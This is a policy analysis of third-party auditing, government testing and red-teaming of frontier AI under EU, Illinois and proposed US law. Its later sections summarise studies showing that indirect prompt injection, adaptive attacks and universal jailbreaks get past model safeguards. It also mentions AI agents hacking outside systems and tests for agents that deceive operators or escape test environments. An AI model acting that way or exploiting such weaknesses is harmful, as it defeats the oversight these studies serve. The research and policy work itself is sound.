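### The European Union's binding duty and voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not expressly require a penetration test or specify who must do the testing, and the act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testers.

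The second layer is guidance on how to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. Providers that sign can show compliance with the act by following the Code, while others must show it another way. The requirement for outside testers is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers covered by Article 55.

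Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. The Code has separate rules on the access and resources that testers receive, and another appendix on protecting the company's own systems.

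A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process with an acceptable result. This avoids paying for a full evaluation of every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself. If its tests miss a new ability, it may wrongly conclude that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and no outsider will examine the new model.

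The Code also excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and finds none. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exemption, a shortage of testers could keep a model off the European market even if the developer had done nothing wrong. But the exemption is easiest to use for risks that few outsiders are competent to test, and those may include the worst ones. A public call at least leaves a record that regulators can inspect.

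Twenty-one organisations have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the chapter relevant here. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. If their models pose systemic risk, Article 55 still binds them wherever they offer those models in the EU, but they haven't committed to Appendix 3.5 and could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

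### What the EU's AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. EU legislators have postponed other parts of the AI Act. For example, the duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

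So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in these dealings, found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative". In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security and safety practices in response.

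In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Their complaint seems fair because, under Appendix 3.5, an outsider tests the model but the developer still decides whether an exemption applies and reports the result.

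### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require outside audits. Another law firm, Cooley, sees the act as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification in its briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

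Most of the act follows California's, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to publish and follow a framework. It adds a requirement that companies hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

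The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. This fills part of the gap in California's law, under which officials may never learn that a company has broken its framework. In Illinois a deviation from the framework is itself a breach of the act, and the auditor must record it. However, the officials who would enforce the act have a right only to the redacted report.

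### Why a compliance audit is not an attack

The Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with one section of the act, not whether the developer is safe. That section requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it. It doesn't mention red-teaming or penetration testing, and the audit report need not include the result of any attack. The auditor gets access to "materials" but no express right to test a live system.

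A developer might promise in its framework to encrypt its model weights and limit access to thirty named employees. An auditor could check the encryption settings, the list of names and the access logs, and correctly report compliance. The next day, a red team could phone the help desk, persuade someone to reset one employee's password, and copy a dummy weights file. The auditor's report would still be accurate, because the company had done everything it promised. Likewise, if a framework promises expert red-teaming of a model before release, the auditor can confirm that experts were hired and their findings recorded, but won't discover a jailbreak the experts missed.

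An audit of whether a company follows its own framework is only as strict as that framework, and most companies committed to little in the frameworks SaferAI scored in 2025. The Illinois audit could give companies more reason to keep their frameworks vague, because an auditor might find them breaking any specific commitment they make.

Compliance audits are still useful because they can catch a company that quietly dropped a promised yearly penetration test, or one that gave a red team four days when its framework promised four weeks. But a legislature that wants red-teaming and penetration testing has to require them explicitly.

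### The two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have gone further than Illinois in two proposals. The first is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026. The second is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader framework as the draft.

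| | Illinois act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
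| Who checks | A competent third party | A licensed verifier | A competent third party | A licensed verifier, in addition to the third party |
| What they check | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance | Adequacy |
| How often | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access to staff and systems | Not expressly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The June draft, and the FRONTIER Act for very large developers, would add an important requirement that a government-licensed "independent verification organization" judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough. A company could no longer pass simply by keeping weak promises. The verifier would also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally.

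Both proposals define "good enough" as a level of safeguards at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange judgment to ask of a testing firm, because a red team can report how long it took to get past a filter but has no special knowledge of how the model will benefit medicine or the economy. Regulations could make the definition more measurable, and both proposals would require the government to set minimum requirements for assessments.

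Neither proposal expressly requires the verifier to attack a model or a network. However, a firm that wants a licence must submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods for approval, so the government could refuse any plan without red-teaming or penetration tests. The right of access to systems also makes such tests possible, whereas Illinois's right to see materials may not. Officials and verifiers would decide whether to include the tests, which keeps the statute flexible but would let a lax official approve a plan that only reviews documents.

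The FRONTIER Act fixes a flaw in the earlier June draft, which required the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve an acceptable level of safety. A verifier could have lost its licence even if the developer had ignored its clear warning. The Act protects a verifier that identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. It also requires the verifier to send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it or negotiate the wording first.

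The bill is more generous to verifiers on liability. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier of the model involved unless they proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Firms may be unwilling to enter the market without such protection, since one lawsuit after a disaster could destroy them. But the protection would remove most of the threat of lawsuits, which helps to keep financial auditors careful, and verifiers' main incentive to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

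In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The June text never went beyond a discussion draft. Its main provisions on transparency and audits would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

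### Too few testers and unfinished methods

Critics doubt that there are enough competent outside testers. The Institute for Security and Technology says the third-party audits in OpenAI's federal blueprint would rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If so, hiring more auditors won't help much, because they would have no agreed way to do the work.

Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They admit that their two highest levels are out of reach and that expanding auditing without losing quality is one of the most urgent challenges. They propose starting with the kinds of audits outsiders can already do, letting firms bring in specialists for subjects such as biology, and accrediting auditors by level and speciality.

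Lawmakers have mostly responded to the shortage of qualified testers by delaying the requirements. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to hire a licensed verifier only once a year had passed since the government licensed one with room for clients. It would also have Congress's Government Accountability Office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. Waiting avoids ordering companies to buy a service that nobody sells, although a slow licensing office could postpone the FRONTIER Act's requirement indefinitely. The shortage is worse for red-teaming than for penetration testing. Many firms can already try to steal a dummy file from a company's network, but far fewer can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A law could require outside penetration tests first and add outside red-teaming as testers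 become available.

### Audits that turn into paperwork

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could devolve into "a checkbox exercise". An auditor with a fixed list, a deadline and a client who wants a clean report has a strong incentive to complete the list and look no further. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, and having outside experts review the quality of audits.

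The laws only partly support this. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for frontier AI, so an auditor may fall back on standards from accounting and ordinary information security, which rely heavily on documents. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a verifier to report any material limit on its access, and would let the government order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. A simpler protection would be to require auditors to disclose publicly, in every report, which attacks testers attempted, if any, how much time they had and how far they got.

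### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor under the Illinois act and both federal proposals. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's results, but an auditor could still be lenient to keep a client.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The federal texts would require verifiers to report their sources of funding and show that they are independent of the industry before receiving a licence. Showing independence may be difficult, since the industry would be a verifier's main customer.

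A regulator could end auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund. The June draft would let CAISI collect fees from large developers to cover its own costs, and Congress could allow similar fees to pay the auditors. Developers would object to giving a firm they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets, which is a reasonable worry because each additional person with access is another possible route for theft. The regulator could let them reject an assigned firm on stated security grounds without letting them choose their own.

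## The case for government testing with power to stop a release

Under the audit laws and bills, a private auditor can do no more than write a critical report. Some legislators and campaigners want the government to test frontier models itself, or decide who does, and to keep dangerous models off the market. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, recommended this to Congress in 2024. It wanted auditors employed or accredited by the government to be able to prohibit a release, and it wanted developers to have to prove that a model is suitable for release. An inconclusive test, such as one where the red team ran out of time, would then not clear the model, whereas the state laws on frontier AI would let the developer release it anyway.

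### Why supporters want the state to do it

Some tests need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments don't share that with software companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide to the committee's Democrats who put a sensible limit on this argument. The aide said that weapons tests may need national security expertise, but that a private tester might well be the expert on whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

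Supporters also argue that only a state can compel access. An invited tester sees the models a developer chooses to show, for as long as the developer allows. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made this point in September 2026 after AI agents had hacked into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

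The argument for a veto is that developers can ignore test results if the government can't stop a release. In an earlier bill, U.S. senators cited testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from frontier models. Voluntary testing has worked better so far than this suggests, since developers have fixed problems that British and American government testers found. But they could fix those problems without giving up the release. Nobody knows what a company would do if the only remedy were to shelve a model for six months while its competitors released theirs.

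### What the government testers do now

CAISI, the American government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Its parent agency, NIST, said the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and refocused it in June 2025. The department assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. No statute established it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the House discussion draft of June 2026 would have written it into law, making it harder for a later secretary to close.

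The UK AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models, covering subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as Claude's safeguards. They published a report on each model only after its release, too late for the public to influence the decision, and did not judge in either report whether the developer should have released the model.

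### Is American testing voluntary?

According to the official text, the American arrangements are voluntary, though some press reports since May 2026 have described them as a licensing system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Its third section, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, gave the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, but does not have to.

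The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework, but would not disclose its contents. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard the tests are or what happens after a bad result. The order's threshold concerns hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at hacking.

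*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, bases its case on what the government did before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from other countries. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

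The think tank calls this a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That slightly overstates the conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the section on testing, and export controls rest on other law. As the Future of Life Institute noted in December, no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. A developer that refuses a government test therefore breaks no law. But it now knows that the government has removed one company's models from public use, so it may not feel free to refuse. This is a poor form of compulsion, because no public rule specifies what a developer has to do to avoid it.

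### The proposals compared

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a statute. The most detailed published text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. A year later, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a different bill with the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes that bill's terms, based on what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters. In October, Cantwell published principles without legislative text. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute published a model law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which no member of Congress appears to have introduced.

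| | Who tests | What triggers a test | What counts as failure | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal act | The Energy Department, with independent assessors where feasible | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | No pass mark | Nobody, on the strength of a result; a developer that won't take part may not deploy |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government auditors, though who runs the tests was in dispute | A decision by the commerce secretary | Lack of "reasonable" precautions, still undefined | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
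| Cantwell's principles | The government and third parties | Continuous testing of models covered by NIST standards | Failure to meet the standards | Undecided |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers | Use or deployment of a covered system | Belonging to the most dangerous class of systems | The statute itself, through a ban |

The Hawley–Blumenthal act is weaker than its reputation as a licensing bill suggests. Developers would have to join a testing programme and give the Energy Department whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. Red teams "with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors" would then attack the model, and the developer would get a formal report. The act would bar a developer that refused to take part from deploying its model, and fine it at least $1 million a day, but it wouldn't bar one that took part and got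 a terrible report. It also sets no waiting period, so a company could apparently release a model during the tests.

The bill's main purpose is to help decide what to do next. Within 360 days, the department would have to use what it had learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and address licensing and certification. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, concedes that the bill gives the department no direct regulatory power but argues that it would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". That is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law first.

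The act's threshold could also become outdated. The act covers anyone who trains, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10^26 operations, with no exemption for small companies. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the act. The department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

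The Senate negotiators' draft would go further because a finding could stop a release. Developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test the products, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. How much the draft would do in practice depends on what "reasonable" means and on who runs the tests, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified as the main dispute. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If negotiators dropped the testing and kept that clause, the country could have less outside checking than it has now.

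The negotiations had stalled by late September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could act only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had said earlier that month that existing authorities were adequate, so he might not sign a bill even if one passed.

Cantwell's principles give more detail on testing than on enforcement. NIST would set and update safety standards, with heightened review for systems that have dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves past their safety controls. Independent auditors would confirm that developers meet the standards. Penalties could be civil or criminal, but her staff have deferred that choice, so the principles may not lead to a power to stop a release.

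Of the four texts, only the Future of Life Institute's would clearly require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it deploys one. The Hawley–Blumenthal act defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban would not cover internal use.

Other bills propose different measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These powers would be useful if a danger came to light after release. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

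### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

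Anthropic's draft differs from the Senate negotiators' draft mainly in who has to go to court. Under the negotiators' draft, the government could block the model and the company would have to sue to release it. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking the model, so the model could presumably stay on the market during the case.

A court hearing protects against an arbitrary veto, but a red team usually can't show that a harm is "imminent". If testers get past a model's safeguards in six hours and obtain working instructions for a pathogen, they have shown that the model could help a terrorist, but not that any terrorist is about to use it. A judge could reasonably find the risk catastrophic and still refuse the order. A standard based on how severe the harm would be and how easily an attacker could cause it would better fit the evidence, and a judge could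 still make the decision.

### A veto in political hands

The most serious objection to a veto is that a president could use it to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines an administration delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It cites the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which the administration has tried to designate a "supply chain risk", as a reason for suspicion.

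These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the export controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. But because the thresholds are secret, nobody outside the government can check whether the controls were legitimate or whether Anthropic and its competitors faced the same test.

The think tank still wants Congress to grant the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This seems right, and it makes the objection an argument for a statute, since the present arrangement has none of these protections. The test questions would have to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But the government could still announce that it had blocked a model, and publish the kind of risk involved and the deadline for reviewing the decision.

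### Delay and thin staffing

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes the bargaining over how much time the June order would give the government with a model. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, about the same as the twenty business days in the EU's code of practice. But the American period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. In the GPT-5.6 case, only twelve days passed between the limited launch and the reported approval of a general one.

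Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Thune replied in effect that guardrails against the gravest threats need not harm the country's position in the AI race. A month's wait for every American developer would not change their order relative to each other, though it would help competitors abroad. A wait with no end date is the larger danger. A statute could prevent this by letting the release go ahead if the government misses its deadline, but a short-staffed agency would then clear models by default, which is worse than having no test.

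Staffing is therefore a large part of the problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal act would give the Energy Department 90 days and no new money to set up a programme able to match sophisticated attackers. Developers want to hire the same people the programme would need, at salaries a government department would struggle to match. Congress could charge large developers fees, as the June House draft proposed for CAISI. It could also follow the Cantwell aide's division of labour, keeping government testers for work that needs secret knowledge and leaving the rest to private firms.

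### Leaks of secrets

If a government can demand model weights, its copies could also be stolen. The Hawley–Blumenthal act allows the Energy Department to request the weights, code and training data, and provides for classified testing, but it has no specific rules for protecting what the department receives. A developer that had spent heavily on protecting its weights would have good reason to object. The June executive order at least attaches confidentiality and cybersecurity conditions to early access.

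Government testers often don't need a copy of the model. They can attack it through a secure connection or on machines the developer controls, and still get access to a version without safeguards. When a classified test can run only on government computers, the law could require regular penetration tests of those computers, with a dummy weights file as the target. It would be odd to demand more security from the company than from an agency that holds a copy of the company's most valuable property. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal act, red teams attack models, but the act requires no penetration tests of anyone's networks.

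### Models from abroad and open weights

A veto works best on a model that runs only on an American company's servers. The Hawley–Blumenthal act counts publishing a model openly as deployment, so an American developer would have to join the testing programme before it released its weights. Cantwell's standards would cover open models too. But a foreign developer can publish weights from abroad, and the US government cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Strict rules at home could also lead some American users to choose untested foreign models.

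Government testers can still be useful when a model's weights are public, because they don't need permission to test it. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It could warn users and federal agencies about weak safeguards, but it could not make DeepSeek fix them. A veto on an open model works best before publication, and only the government of the country where the developer works is likely to have one.

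China requires tests before release, but largely for other dangers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) oblige providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical document, since turned into a national standard, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of a random sample of answers acceptable. Providers may do the assessment themselves. The document has the numerical pass mark that the American proposals lack, but its 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. A model could pass and still help someone attack a power grid. The duty also covers only services offered to the public in China, so it gives little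 protection to someone elsewhere who downloads the weights.

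## What attacks on a model can and cannot show about its safety

Proposals for mandatory red-teaming assume that attacking a model produces useful evidence about its safety. Few people doubt this when an attack succeeds, because the testers have the harmful output. People disagree about what to conclude when skilled attackers fail, or when a developer says it has fixed everything they found.

Supporters can point to flaws that testers found and developers fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found dozens of vulnerabilities while testing biosecurity safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most or all harmful requests in a subject. CAISI, its American counterpart, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon,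 an attacker could in certain conditions have taken over a session and impersonated the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

### The charge of theatre

Critics reply that finding a few flaws doesn't justify the reassurance companies draw from red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the DEF CON conference. It found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or which harms it should cover. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers in others had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whichever harms were easiest to produce. Companies published examples of the harmful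 behaviour in only half the cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. But they found that in all six cases they examined, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to what companies and governments claimed red-teaming could do, and they wanted more of it, with clearer rules.

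Some of this evidence is dated. The six cases come from the first years of chatbots, and the team could study only what companies had disclosed. Developers now sometimes delay a model over safety concerns. OpenAI did so in 2026 with parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Practitioners have also accepted part of the criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and argues for attacking whole products as a real adversary would.

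The newest version of the critique concerns whether anyone can check the results. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, complain that a developer may announce that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, yet almost never publishes the test procedure or explains how it chose the danger threshold. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more important claims, but they often get less for safety claims like these.

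Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that confidential reviewers examine any material too dangerous or sensitive to publish. If confidential review is impossible, a company could still mention the test but could not rely on it to claim that a model is safe enough. They wrote the proposal for papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but it would also suit a disclosure law, where it would stop a company from justifying a release mainly with a test that nobody else has seen.

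### Public contests

The largest experiments on model safeguards are contests open to anyone. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK institute and several leading developers as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as databases and payment systems. The organisers built agents from 22 models and put them in 44 simulated jobs, each with rules the agent had to follow. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break these rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, for instance by getting an agent to disclose another patient's medical records. Automated graders judged the attempts, and human experts could review appeals.

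Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attackers did best with indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material that the agent reads while working for somebody else. These attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed straight into the conversation. The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

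*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, harder contest, in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model again failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

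These figures don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause and could read the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. But they had only one turn to fool the agent, while some real attackers can adapt to its replies. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The contests are much better evidence that flaws exist. If hundreds of strangers can break every leading model in a few weeks, a developer that says its model can't be broken is very probably wrong.

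Later models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement against known attacks, but a real attacker could invent new ones for Astra.

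### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Testing a model only with known attacks can make it look safer than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually from tests with a fixed set of old attacks or a weak automated search. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

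One of the defences was a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. Existing attacks succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time, and the adapted attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Four other defences were filters that inspect text for signs of an attack. The adapted attack beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

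The team also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. This shows that a developer who tests only with automated tools will probably miss some vulnerabilities. It doesn't show that a typical human attacker does better than the program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd.

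The experiment is limited evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues mostly studied defences one at a time, whereas a developer can combine several and close the accounts of people who keep attacking. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget to find out whether a defence could be broken, not what it would cost a criminal to break it. They accept that filters still help stop unsophisticated attackers.

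Nevertheless, their results strengthen the objection to writing a fixed list of jailbreaks into law, since developers could train against the list without making their models much safer. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem in its tests of Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking program that it had kept out of Astra's training, and it ran separate tests with programs that change tactics in response to the model's answers. These precautions help, but OpenAI still designed both the attacks and the defences.

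### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

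In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, said that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, while ten minutes was enough for other harmful content. Developers had evidently put most of their effort into the worst dangers. Davies also found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation. Improvements in resistance came from developers' work on safeguards.

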